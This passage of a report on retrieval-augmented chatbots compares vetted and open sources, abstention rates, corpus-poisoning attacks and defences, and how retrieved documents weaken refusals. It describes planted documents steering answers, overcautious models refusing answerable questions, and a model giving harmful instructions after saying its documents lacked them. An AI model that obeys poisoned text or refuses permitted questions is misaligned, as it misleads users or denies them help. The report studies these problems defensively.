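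The studies also provide little evidence about strict vetting. Expert AI, the product closest to a closed, vetted corpus, appeared only in the NYU study, where its refusals make its score hard to interpret. The study in which the clinical tools did best did not include Expert AI.

To measure the effect of the sources alone, someone would have to change only the collection and keep the model, instructions and layout the same, as Japanese researchers did with a cancer chatbot. Wolters Kluwer and OpenEvidence could run that experiment on their own products, but outside researchers would need the companies' help. Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's chief executive, told Palmer that the company will grant API access case by case, and only if it can be "very vocal about giving them notes" on how to do the research.

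## What is lost when the corpus lacks the answer

Two small studies come closer to isolating the effect of the sources than the tests of legal and medical products do. In each, researchers gave the same language models the same questions and changed mainly the documents the models could read. In both studies, the models left more questions unanswered when they could read only the vetted collection.

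### An Icelandic archive and the open web

Einarsson and colleagues had Gemini answer 287 questions about Iceland and the EU twice, once from Evrópuvefur's archive and once with web search. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the 574 answers, some of which went to more than one reviewer, for a total of 551 evaluations. The reviewers marked each answer on seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether it addressed the question and whether it was factually accurate. They could also flag sources they thought unfit.

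Archive answers addressed the question in 48.5% of evaluations and web answers in 91.5%. Of the 179 questions for which reviewers judged both versions, 82 were addressed only by the web answer and 8 only by the archive answer. The archive did worst on questions about people's positions in the current debate, leaving 59% unanswered, as expected since its articles stop in 2013. But it also left 55% of the questions about historical context unanswered.

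A reply that the archive holds too little information tends to fail several other criteria, so the table covers only the evaluations in which the answer addressed the question.

| Criterion | Archive answers that passed | Web answers that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Factually accurate | 89% | 85% |
| Relevant sources | 78% | 65% |
| Reads well in Icelandic | 92% | 81% |
| Publishable with minor edits | 87% | 72% |

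Of the four differences, only the one in accuracy is not statistically significant. The two columns also cover different questions, and the archive's may be easier, since its contributors had already written about them. So there is little sign that the archive made answers more accurate, and it mostly changed how many questions got an answer.

Reviewers flagged at least one source in 35% of the web answers and 6% of the archive answers, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Reviewers could flag a web page as untrustworthy or irrelevant, but an archive article only as outdated, so a one-sided archive article would not have been flagged. Even so, 87 of the 110 flags on web pages were for untrustworthiness, and the writing gave readers no warning, because web answers with a flagged source addressed the question, kept to its scope and read about as well as the others.

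The web prompt already asked the model to avoid blogs and partisan sites. It also listed trusted domains, but in the prompt test described earlier, the list raised the share of citations to those domains only from 12% to 21%. In the main study, the web answers never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and Iceland's most widely used news source. The prompt test used the same model, questions and search tool, but its answers cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without. The only differences Einarsson and colleagues could find were a few days between the runs and the format in which the software collected citations. An operator who audits a chatbot's web sources therefore can't assume that the result will hold after a small change in the set-up.

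The study has several weaknesses. Reviewers could see the sources, so they knew which mode had produced each answer. Only 82 answers had more than one reviewer, and those reviewers often disagreed about whether an answer was publishable. Two people independently flagged a source on just six answers, which is too few to tell how reliable the flags are. A model wrote the questions, and the study covers one service in one language. The archive was an extreme case, because nobody had updated it for 13 years. The 48.5% reflects that neglect as well as the restriction, and a maintained archive would presumably have done better.

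### A cancer chatbot with three sources

Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, compared chatbots that used a vetted site, Google results or no documents. The vetted site was the Cancer Information Service of Japan's National Cancer Center, which medical professionals write and review. The researchers paired each of the three options with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and the resulting six chatbots each answered 62 questions in Japanese in 2024. The site covered 31 of the questions. The researchers based the other 31 on posts to Yahoo! Answers, after confirming that the site did not cover them.

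They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained invented names or terms, or incorrect or unsubstantiated claims that could cause medical harm.

| Documents | Model | No answer, of 62 | Hallucinations on the 31 covered questions | Hallucinations on the 31 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted site | GPT-4 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Vetted site | GPT-3.5 | 32 | 2 | 0 |
| Google results | GPT-4 | 32 | 2 | 6 |
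| Google results | GPT-3.5 | 12 | 3 | 11 |
| None | GPT-4 | 0 | 12 | 11 |
| None | GPT-3.5 | 0 | 15 | 10 |

With the vetted site, GPT-4 hallucinated on 0% of the 62 questions and GPT-3.5 on 3%, but they gave no answer to 65% and 52%. With Google, they hallucinated on 13% and 23% and gave no answer to 52% and 19%. With no documents, they answered every question and hallucinated on 37% and 40%. The main Google hallucination rates in the paper's abstract, 6% and 10%, cover only the questions that the vetted site could answer, and most of the Google chatbots' errors were on the other questions. When asked which mushroom works best against cancer, both Google chatbots named turkey tail, a claim the researchers classed as lacking evidence.

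With the vetted site, both models declined all 31 questions that the site did not cover. GPT-4 also declined 9 of the 31 that it did cover, while GPT-3.5 declined 1. Nishisako and colleagues suspect faults in the search or in how they structured the pages. But both models searched the same pages, so such faults can't fully explain the difference, and GPT-4 was probably also more cautious.

The refusal rates are a poor guide to how often real patients would be refused, because the researchers deliberately took half the questions from outside the site. One clinician classified most of the answers and consulted a second on doubtful ones. The models are old, and a current model without documents would presumably invent fewer hospitals. The ranking of the three sources is more likely to hold than the rates.

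### Judging whether the passages are enough

The argument that a closed system will decline when it should assumed that a search for a missing answer returns only poor matches. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, show that this is true only for some questions. They used SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage. Counting how many of a question's words appear in the passage separated answerable questions from unrelated ones almost perfectly, with a score of 0.993, where 0.5 is chance. For unanswerable questions that people had written about the same passage, the score fell to 0.573. A hospital could use a cut-off based on word overlap to screen out questions about parking fines, but the cut-off would let through a question about a child's dose when the leaflet gives only the adult dose.

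The better test is whether the passages contain an answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines passages C as sufficient context for a question Q if and only if some answer A′ is plausible for Q given the information in C.

Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, illustrate this with a question about which famous laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its code. A passage that places the room at CERN is sufficient. A passage explaining that mistyped addresses cause 404 errors is relevant but doesn't answer the question. Ambiguity can also make a context insufficient. "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas, but adding a sentence about a weekend train to Marseille does.

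Software can apply this definition while the user waits, because applying it doesn't require knowing the right answer. Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge 115 pairs of questions and passages that people had already labelled, and it agreed with 93% of the labels. But the definition does not require the passages to be true, so an outdated guideline counts as sufficient for a question about a dose if it states one.

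Declining whenever the passages are insufficient would waste some good answers. The models that Joren and colleagues tested were right on 35–62% of questions with insufficient context. Often they already knew the answer, and sometimes the passage supplied a missing step or the question had only two possible answers. So the researchers combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence to estimate the chance of a wrong answer. They used logistic regression, which has the form

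P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b·s + d·m)),

where s is 1 if the passages are sufficient and 0 if not, m is the model's own estimate that it is right, and the software fits a, b and d to past answers. If the result exceeds a limit that the operator sets, the system declines. This raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2–10%. But it does so partly by letting through answers from memory, which the owner of a closed corpus wanted to keep out. That owner would have to use the sufficiency label alone and accept more refusals.

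Running a large model on every question to judge the passages is expensive. Chen and colleagues built a cheaper check, RINSE, that runs before the system writes anything. It tests whether the passages cover every part of the question and whether any passage offers an answer, and has a small language model judge the passages together. RINSE is useful but still makes mistakes. Given a sufficient and an insufficient set of passages, it ranked the sufficient one higher 84% of the time, compared with 78% for a frontier model asked directly.

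### How often models decline when they should

Many systems rely only on an instruction in the prompt to stop the model from answering when the documents lack the answer. Chen and colleagues told 12 open models with up to 32 billion parameters to reply "unanswerable" in such cases. The models still answered 40% to 99% of the questions for which the documents had insufficient evidence, and some refused more than a quarter of the questions they could have answered.

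*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that models often detect that a question lacks necessary information but answer it anyway. Frontier models declined only 19–41% of such questions. The test did not involve retrieval, but the result is a reason to have separate software decide whether to answer.

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) gave 27 models a March 2025 copy of the wiki for the video game *Minecraft* and asked 300 questions about features that the wiki documented later. A reply counted as correct only if the model acknowledged that it lacked the answer. On average, models did so 17% of the time without documents and 56% with one search. Letting them request up to two more searches lowered the rate to 46%, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. One model correctly declined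 a question about a new creature, the Sulfur Cube, after the first search, but after searching further it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes.

Many of the failures were denials rather than guesses. When asked how much protection copper horse armour gives, a Qwen model replied that the game had no such item, so it would give none. The armour had been in the wiki since July 2025. A public chatbot whose archive predates a new benefit could similarly tell a citizen that the benefit does not exist.

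Retrieval seems to have had the opposite effect in the study by Joren and colleagues, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined less often with documents (52% of questions) than without them (84%). Only part of that drop was an improvement, which came from questions the documents made answerable. Rashtchian and Juan report that Google's Gemma gave wrong answers to 10% of questions without documents and to 66% when the documents were insufficient. Thakur and colleagues also scored replies differently from Joren and colleagues, because they did not credit denials as abstentions. Both studies found that a system can be given related documents and still fail to detect that they lack the answer.

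Thakur and colleagues found no significant link between a model's rate of correct abstention and its size or release date, although larger models answered more questions correctly. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a model with 3 billion parameters, trained to decline unanswerable questions, that matched or beat much larger models at doing so. When Thakur and colleagues tested it and two other models trained to decline, all three declined more unanswerable questions but also attempted fewer answerable ones. One model's rate of correct abstention rose from 36% to 89%, but it then attempted only 44% of the questions it had documents for. *RefusalBench* (2025) found similar overcaution in GPT-4o, which refused over 60% of answerable questions in one test.

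Products differ just as widely in how often they answer questions their documents don't cover. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) loaded the same 1,000 documents into three commercial RAG products and asked 1,000 questions, three times each. By accident, the documents lacked the answers to 18 of the questions. CustomGPT.ai's product answered these 17% of the time, OpenAI's 22% and Google's, which ran on a small Gemini model, 98%. All three were right on 97–98% of the questions they attempted, so an ordinary accuracy test would have rated them about equal. CustomGPT.ai's product also declined to answer 11% of all questions, although the documents lacked answers to fewer than 2%. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, though they ranked OpenAI's product first overall, and 18 questions is a small sample.

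People often ask several things at once, and the collection may cover only some of them. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, tested how models handle such questions with 30 cases, such as a student asking about an overseas degree, an English test and a grade average when the material covers only two of the three. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the missing parts, and a small Llama model did so for about 90%. Adding one sentence that told the models to answer only from the material and to name any gap cut these rates to 0% and 6%.

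This is far better than the results of Chen and colleagues, probably because their passages were chosen to look as if they held the answer. The remaining fault in Mohammadi's test was exaggeration. For example, a model's answer gave 6.5 as the required score when, according to the source material, most programmes require 6.5. By the stricter of two automatic judges, 17–19% of the covered parts contained an added or strengthened claim. Mohammadi wrote all the cases alone and describes the work as a pilot.

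### Whose questions the collection misses

A collection's gaps depend on what its writers were interested in and when they stopped writing. People who ask about recent events clearly lose out, as in Iceland. Losses for other groups can be harder to notice because the system may still give them an answer.

*Promise or Precaution* (Benjamin, Masters and colleagues, 2026) examined how OpenEvidence, the clinical tool that answers from medical journals, serves doctors outside the United States. In mid-2025, eleven clinicians in six countries asked it about ten common conditions, first naming their hospital and country. They rated 88% of the answers as completely or almost entirely accurate, but none of the references came from the Global South, and most came from the United States. For a child with a fever in Kenya, the tool did not mention malaria. For a Canadian patient with chest pain, it did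 not cite the Canadian guidelines. A twelfth clinician, in India, could not get access to the tool.

These failures are hard to recognize as gaps in the corpus. The doctor in Kenya received a fluent answer with real references, and a sufficiency check would probably have accepted the passages, since American articles do support a plausible answer about childhood fever. The check would catch the problem only if it tested whether the passages were sufficient for a patient in Kenya.

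The evidence is thin. The eleven clinicians were also the researchers, three of them produced all 21 of the American ratings, and four of the eight others worked in Taiwan. They ran each question once per location, so some differences may be due to chance. The finding about missing references is more reliable because anyone can check a reference list. Benjamin and colleagues suggest weighting the search by how common a disease is in a region as well as by how much researchers have published about it.

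That would help with malaria but not with rare diseases, which have few patients and few studies. A closed medical collection probably covers rare diseases poorly for the same reason it covers Kenya poorly, though nobody in these studies measured this. Patients with rare diseases may also have the fewest alternatives, since their own doctor may never have seen another case.

In small languages, both vetted collections and the open web can lack answers. Icelandic has only about 370,000 speakers, so few people can write a vetted collection, and Einarsson and colleagues warn that reliable Icelandic pages are scarce or absent on many of the referendum questions, which leaves room for propaganda. Opening the system to the web therefore helps these users less than it helps English speakers. Japanese has far more speakers, but Nishisako and colleagues cite earlier research showing that many Japanese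 websites carry misinformation about cancer. A vetted collection is more valuable when the open web is poor, even if the collection covers less.

### When a refusal is better than a mistake

An operator can count both kinds of loss when comparing a closed system with an open one. The figures below are invented. The closed system is the one from the earlier example of 1,000 questions, and the open system searches the web.

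| Per 1,000 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 684 | 64 | 252 |
| Open | 860 | 120 | 20 |

Let W be the cost of a wrong answer and R the cost of a refusal, each measured by how much worse off the user is than with a right answer. The closed system is better when

64W + 252R < 120W + 20R,

which simplifies to

W/R > 232/56 ≈ 4.1.

The open system replaces 232 refusals with 176 right answers and 56 wrong ones, so 76% of its extra answers are right. Someone who would accept an answer with a 76% chance of being right should prefer the open system. The closed system is better only if a wrong answer is more than about 4.1 times as harmful as a refusal.

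The scoring scheme used by do Rosario and colleagues gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −4 for a wrong answer. Under the earlier rule for when to answer, a system should answer only if it is at least 80% sure. Compared with a right answer, a refusal loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 5. At that ratio, the closed system in the example does slightly better.

The two studies of sources give very different break-even points. In the Icelandic evaluations, the share of questions addressed and the accuracy of those answers imply about 5 inaccurate answers and 52 non-answers per 100 questions for the archive, and about 14 inaccurate answers and 9 non-answers for the web. The archive is then better only if an inaccurate answer does at least about five times as much harm as a non-answer. This figure is rough because the difference in accuracy could be due to chance, and it ignores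 the harm of citing a propaganda site for a true statement.

In the Japanese test, GPT-4 gave 8 more refusals and 8 fewer hallucinations with the vetted site than with Google. The vetted site was therefore better if a hallucination does more harm than a refusal, as it surely does for cancer patients. For GPT-3.5, a hallucination would have to be more than 1.7 times as harmful as a refusal for the vetted site to be better. Different questions would have given different ratios, but the contrast with Iceland makes sense, because web search had much more to offer on a current political debate than on unproven cancer cures.

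### Where refused users go next

This calculation leaves out what users do after a refusal. No study seems to have tracked this, so any estimate of the effect has to rest on assumptions.

Suppose that half of the 252 people whom the closed system turns away ask a general chatbot instead, and it is right two thirds of the time. (In the test of commercial products, 61% of the answers given without support from the documents were right.) Those 126 people get 84 right answers and 42 wrong ones. Counting the answers from both systems, the closed system's users end up with 106 wrong answers and 126 unanswered questions. The closed system is now better only if a wrong answer does more than 7.6 times as much harm as an unanswered question (106/14). If all 252 people went to the chatbot, the total would be 148 wrong answers, more than the open system's 120, but the institution's records would still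 include only the 64 from its own system.

If half of them reach a human adviser who answers correctly, the total stays at 64 wrong answers and the break-even ratio falls to 1.9 (106/56). The case for a closed corpus thus depends heavily on whether someone is available to take the questions the software declines, and a tenant facing eviction may have only the chatbot to ask on a Sunday night.

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, answers only from guidance published on GOV.UK. In its first public pilot, some people got no answer because of how they had phrased their question, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The team then had the chatbot ask a clarifying question when the original was ambiguous. It now answers 88% of questions within its scope. That figure excludes questions that government guidance doesn't cover,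 which the chatbot is designed not to answer.

The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that when the guidance covers only part of a question, the chatbot gives a partial answer and points to the most relevant page. The team's assessors often mark these answers as inaccurate because they are incomplete, though most users would probably prefer them to a refusal. Some users wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal records, and the team is working on transferring them to one within the same chat.

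When a chatbot cannot answer, even a sentence on where to turn can help. The Japanese chatbots gave no answer 116 times and added such advice in only 18 of those cases. One was asked which hospital in northern Sapporo a friend with bile duct cancer should go to. It replied that its text did not include hospitals there and suggested a cancer support centre whose staff could find one. GPT-4 without documents listed hospitals, including one that does not exist.

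## Whether a vetted corpus can be kept clean

An attacker who wants to change a closed system's answers has to get false text into its collection. The difficulty depends on who can add or edit documents, and that is often more people than the word "vetted" suggests.

The collection behind NIST's chatbot is easy to protect because it holds only NIST's own publications. A staff wiki searched by a company assistant is harder to protect, because any employee, or anyone who steals an employee's password, can edit it. *DenialRAG* (2026) also mentions shared documentation and material imported from other organisations, whose security the owner does not control. A medical tool that takes in millions of journal articles through an automatic feed relies on the journals' reviewers to check the articles, because its own staff could not read them all.

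Some contributors have a reason to place documents in a collection so that the system gives answers they chose, which researchers call corpus poisoning. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a seller who wants a product to appear in unrelated searches on a shopping site, and of someone who wants a legal tool to retrieve an incorrect judgment.

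### What a poisoned document has to do

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, worked out two conditions for a successful attack. If Q is the question the attacker is targeting and R the answer the attacker wants, a poisoned text P has to satisfy

P ∈ top-k(Q) and LLM(Q, P) = R.

The first condition is that the search returns P among its k passages for Q. The second is that the model answers R when P is the only passage it reads. If it does, it will probably also answer R when it reads P alongside other passages.

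They tested this on 100 questions, using a copy of Wikipedia split into 2.7 million passages and a search that returned five of them. Text that matched the question but contained no false claim always came up, but it produced the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. False claims not adapted to the search came up about half the time and produced the attacker's answer 69% of the time. Texts that contained a false claim and were adapted to the search did so 97% of the time, with five texts planted per question.

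The size of the collection gave little protection. In a set of 8.8 million web passages, the same attack succeeded 91% of the time. A poisoned text only has to outrank the passages about its own question, and there may be very few.

The 97% is less alarming than it looks, though, because the attacker planted five texts and the search returned five, so nearly everything the model read came from the attacker. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when the retrieved passages include more poisoned texts than correct ones, and introduces an attack that needs only one poisoned document.

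### One document among ten

In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) tried that attack on four kinds of system, all running on GPT-5-mini. The test used 921 questions from a standard set, and for each one the search already returned a passage with the correct answer. Korn then added one poisoned document per question, containing a false answer and a claim that sources saying otherwise were out of date.

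For comparison, Korn also planted ordinary wrong passages, which contradicted the truth without such tricks. In most of the systems, the search returned these only about 60% of the time. The table's last two columns cover only questions that the system answered correctly before the poisoning, and the last one also leaves out cases where the system never received the wrong passage.

| System | Right before poisoning | Fooled by the crafted document | Fooled by an ordinary wrong passage |
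|---|---|---|---|
| One search, one answer | 92% | 82% | 49% |
| Agent that can search repeatedly | 92% | 44% | 15% |
| Ten agents that debate, one passage each | 57% | 46% | 45% |
| Recursive reader | 92% | 24% | 16% |

The recursive reader writes code to sort and compare everything on the topic, typically about 2,600 passages instead of ten. It may have resisted the attack because it reasons better or because it saw so much correct text, and Korn could not separate the two explanations. The debating agents often failed to agree on an answer even without an attack, although Korn's version of them differed from the original design.

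The attacker in this test did not know which system would read the document, so a tailored attack might work better against the agent and the recursive reader. Even so, the results are a good reason to avoid the simplest design for a collection that many people can edit.

An attack's success also depends on the model and the collection. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports a 93% success rate against Llama 4 and warns that testing a single model can greatly misjudge the threat. Attacks tuned for one collection failed completely on another. These experiments were small, with 9 cases in a pilot and 25 in a follow-up, but they suggest that operators should test defences on the collection they will protect.

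### Controlling what goes in

The most direct defence is to let fewer people add or change documents in the collection. The owner can also record where each document came from, who submitted and approved it, and every later change. A digital signature on each document lets software detect any alteration after approval.

None of this establishes that a document is true. If an authorised editor approves an incorrect dose, the signature will still be valid and the record complete. Once the error is discovered, though, the owner can use the record to find and remove everything else from the same contributor or supplier.

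Researchers have paid little attention to defending the collection itself. Xu and colleagues surveyed 135 papers published up to April 2026 and found 42 attacks that begin by planting something in the collection, but only four defences that work mainly there. One defence controls access and records provenance, and another attaches cryptographic proof of origin to the evidence behind an answer. The other two trace a bad answer back to the passages responsible. None tests how well human reviewers catch planted errors, although human review is what makes a collection vetted.

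Reviewing documents before they enter the index should help, but it isn't easy. Software can look for unnatural wording by using a small language model to measure how improbable a text is. This works on attacks that insert strings of odd words. But when Kumar and Sahaym (2026) tried it in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, it missed every one of PoisonedRAG's Wikipedia passages, because a language model had written them and they read normally.

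A reviewer cannot reject documents for contradicting older ones either, because a genuine new guideline also says the previous advice is out of date, the claim that made Korn's crafted document so persuasive. Someone has to check the new figure against its original source, and a publisher may be able to do that for a few hundred guidelines but not for millions of articles.

### Comparing answers from separate passages

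Even if a poisoned document gets into the corpus, the system can limit its influence. In RobustRAG, one of the defences that Xu and colleagues describe, the model answers separately from each retrieved passage or group of passages, so a single poisoned passage can corrupt only one of these answers. Software then combines the answers.

Suppose that the system retrieves k passages, m of them are poisoned, and every clean passage is enough to answer the question. A simple majority vote then gives the right answer as long as

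k − m > m.

A vote across five passages still gives the correct answer when two are poisoned, provided the other three all contain it. If only one clean passage contains the answer and the rest give none, a single poisoned passage produces a tie.

For some questions, RobustRAG's answer provably stays correct whatever an attacker writes, as long as the number of poisoned passages stays within a fixed limit. Such a proof is stronger evidence than surviving one particular attack, but it covered 69–71% of questions on a multiple-choice test and only 31–38% on an open-ended version.

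Pathmanathan and colleagues object that few real searches return several passages that can each answer the question alone. They also think running a large model several times per question takes too much computation. The first objection is especially serious for a vetted collection. Good editors remove duplicates and keep one current page on each subject, so there may be no other pages to outvote a poisoned one.

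### RAGPart and RAGMask

In December 2025, Pathmanathan and colleagues published two methods meant to keep poisoned documents from reaching the model. Both change only the search step.

RAGPart splits each document into fragments, five in the main tests, and turns each fragment into a vector. It averages the vectors in every combination of three, which gives ten versions of the document. The system searches all ten sets of versions and keeps the documents that come up most often. If an attacker's text for attracting the search is in only one fragment, averaging dilutes its effect.

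RAGMask retrieves more documents than it needs. It then hides one short stretch of each document at a time and measures how much less closely the document matches the question. If the match depends heavily on one stretch, RAGMask removes that stretch and ranks the documents again.

The table shows results for four embedding models on questions about Wikipedia, under a new attack that the researchers built to produce natural-looking text. Each cell gives the rate with no defence, with RAGPart and with RAGMask, in that order.

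| Embedding model | Poisoned document retrieved | Correct document retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 91% → 6% / 8% | 78% → 54% / 69% |
| ANCE | 79% → 3% / 8% | 55% → 18% / 35% |
| Multilingual E5 | 81% → 7% / 4% | 94% → 76% / 80% |
| GTE Large | 70% → 5% / 7% | 69% → 49% / 59% |

Both methods stopped most of the attacks, but with the best embedding model they raised the share of questions for which the search failed to find a correct document from 6% to 20–24%. These figures do not support the paper's claim that the methods preserve the usefulness of ordinary searches. In a closed system, the extra failures would become refusals or guesses.

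An operator can make the RAGMask defence less strict. In one test on financial questions, the strict setting let 7% of attacks through and found a correct document 66% of the time, compared with 74% with no defence. A looser setting raised that 66% to 73% but let 28% of attacks through. If only a few trusted editors can change a collection, the strict setting's loss of search quality may harm users more than the attacks would.

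RAGPart does most of its computing when it builds the index, which becomes ten times as large. RAGMask has to encode many altered copies of the documents for every question, though this still takes less computing than running the large model repeatedly.

Neither method can stop a false document that is relevant to the question. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a document stating that Mount Everest is in Spain. A search for where Everest is should return that document, since the search measures only subject matter. Their methods are designed to stop irrelevant documents that someone has disguised as relevant, so they would do little against an employee who changes one number in the correct guideline.

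### How realistic the tests are

A defence may look effective because the attack it was tested on was easy to recognise. Many test attacks copy the target question word for word into the poisoned text, which real documents seldom do. Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 published evaluations of defences and confirmed that 8 used poisoned texts of this kind. Another 5 had a different giveaway, such as repetition or length. In one, every clean text was 100 words long and the poisoned ones had 119 to 162, so counting words would have identified the attacks almost perfectly.

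They then deleted the copied question from PoisonedRAG's texts and changed nothing else. The search still returned 93% of the texts for their target questions, but their reconstruction of a published content filter now missed 76% of the texts, up from 19%. The filter had apparently been detecting the copied question more than the falsehood.

The same problem may affect *GuardRAG* (2026), a newer defence. It cut the average success rate of what appears to be the PoisonedRAG attack to between 0.8% and 8%, depending on the set of questions. A test without the copied question would show how much of that protection remains against a more careful attacker.

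Twelve of the 21 evaluations also failed to report how often the defence removed clean documents at the setting its designers would use. If the defence removes the only document that answers a question, the system loses the answer. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, a method that looks for contradictions between passages removed 42% of clean documents and took about seven seconds per question on an ordinary processor.

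A realistic test also needs an attacker who knows how the defence works. Xu and colleagues found few such tests and singled out those of RobustRAG and of RAGShield, a defence that checks numerical claims across sources and over time. Pathmanathan and colleagues built a new attack, but they trained it to get past the search rather than their own defences. When Kumar and Sahaym let an attacker adapt to their own detector, 98% of the poisoned documents got through.

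Most defences are also designed for attackers who have picked specific questions in advance. About half of the attacks in the survey have broader aims, such as influencing the answers to any question about one company or extracting a collection's private contents. Only 2 of the 56 defences address these aims. Individual papers are narrower still. *RAGuard* (2026), for example, covers false facts but not hidden instructions, slanted opinions or floods of irrelevant text.

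*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tested 13 attacks and seven defences and concluded that current defences "fail to provide robust protection". Nothing published since gives an owner good reason to let many people write to a collection and rely on a filter.

### Errors that nobody planted

Most owners of vetted collections will probably have more trouble with documents that were acceptable when they were added than with documents that were unacceptable from the start. Journals retract papers, medical bodies replace guidelines and higher courts overrule judgments. A retraction changes the journal's own record but not a copy that somebody indexed the year before.

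Korn's ordinary wrong passages were meant to represent documents like these. When the search returned one, it misled the simplest system on about half of the questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. The figure for real documents could be lower, because an old guideline usually has a date on it, while Korn's passages were written to look plausible. But it could be higher, because a correct passage was nearly always available in Korn's test. If the outdated guideline is the only one in the collection, nothing contradicts it except what the model learned in training, and a model instructed to answer only from the documents is supposed to ignore that.

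The tests of legal and medical tools found several such errors but did not measure how common they are. The closest thing to a rate comes from the Icelandic study, in which reviewers flagged 6% of archive answers for outdated sources. That figure probably understates the problem because the archive often gave no answer.

Some documents contain errors before they enter the corpus. If a journal publishes a machine-written article with invented results, peer review has already failed by the time a feed delivers the article to a medical tool. The article may be well written, carry a real journal's name and pass every provenance check.

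Software can compare the collection with published lists of retractions every night and remove any matches. If a court judgment's status has changed but it has to stay in the collection, the software can attach a warning. Every chunk of the document needs the warning, because the model may receive page 12 without the notice on page 1. The model can still ignore it. Ask Practical Law AI described an abandoned abortion test as current law, even though the articles it drew on discussed the change.

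People have to reread guidelines to keep them current. Suppose a health service has 10,000 pages of guidance and reviews each page every three years. Its editors would have to check about 13 pages every working day. If the facts behind a page change at a random time, the page will be wrong for an average of 18 months before its next review. The service could shorten this delay for drug doses by reviewing them every few months, and review pages on healthy eating much less often.

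### Harmless documents and harmful requests

Even a clean collection can affect whether a model refuses harmful requests, such as questions about how to commit a crime. Developers do most of the training for these refusals without retrieved documents. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested whether the refusals still work when a model has documents to read.

"RAG LLMs are Not Safer" tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia. When given the paragraphs, the models had to answer only from them. Another model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether each response was safe. Eight of the models behaved markedly differently with the paragraphs, mostly for the worse. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe responses rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

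Wikipedia contains some dangerous information, but An and colleagues found a harmful answer in only 5.3% of the sets of paragraphs. When the paragraphs were safe, Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe responses 7.9% of the time. Because safe sets were much more common, they accounted for 82% of its unsafe responses. GPT-4o's rate of unsafe responses rose from 3.6% without documents to 11.4% with safe ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%.

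An and colleagues read a sample of these responses. They found that the model sometimes put harmless information to harmful use, for example by drawing on a text about police tracking vehicles to advise someone on avoiding the police. In other cases it added knowledge from its training, although the prompt had told it to use only the documents. They suspect that a model summarising documents treats the request as ordinary work and is less likely to refuse.

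An and colleagues defined "unsafe" broadly, including unauthorised legal advice and tailored financial advice, which some closed systems are built to provide. They acknowledge that a collection of statutes might call for a different definition.

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) separated the possible causes by choosing the documents themselves instead of using a search. They tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 346 harmful questions. Each model answered with no documents, with documents that included the harmful answer, with documents on the same topic that lacked it, and with random harmless documents. The table shows how often the models gave the correct answer to a harmful question, so lower is better.

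| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic, no answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 26% | 75% | 9% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 6% | 41% | 4% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 | 26% | 91% | 19% | 1% |
| Phi-4 | 10% | 41% | 13% | 3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 16% | 83% | 17% | 2% |

Three automatic judges also rated each response, and the researchers counted it as harmful if at least two rated it harmful. All five models gave harmful responses most often when the documents included the answer. With documents that were only on topic, Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about as safe as with no documents, or safer, and Phi was slightly less safe. Only Qwen gave harmful responses clearly more often, even though it was hardly more likely to give the exact answer the researchers were looking for. In one case its response stated that the documents lacked the information, then gave harmful instructions anyway.

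This substantially narrows the earlier finding that harmless documents can weaken a model's refusals, because in this test they clearly did so for one model in five. A long prompt alone is not enough to weaken refusals, since the models were safest with random documents. The two studies' results may differ partly because An and colleagues counted a set of paragraphs as unsafe only if two models both flagged it, so some of their "safe" sets may have held part of an answer. The studies also tested different models, and neither covers those of late 2026. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because the questions would have broken the providers' terms of use.

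Some of the apparent safety came from missing information. Given random documents, Phi-4 declined a question about causing fatal car accidents because the documents did not mention the subject. Without documents, it had refused because the request was harmful, and had suggested where to get help. A closed system that declines because its documents do not cover a subject may answer once someone adds a document that does.

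Vetting might not keep that document out. Editors check whether a text is accurate and current, and a drug reference has to say which doses are lethal because doctors need to know. The same page is dangerous for a patient in crisis. Ministral and Qwen gave noticeably more harmful responses about suicide and self-harm when the documents contained the answer. The tests measured only the models' own refusals, and a real product can also filter questions, retrieved passages and answers. A hospital that opens its doctors' chatbot to patients would need to test those refusals and filters again with its own documents loaded, because a model that behaves safely without documents may not do so with them.

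## Who decides which sources are allowed

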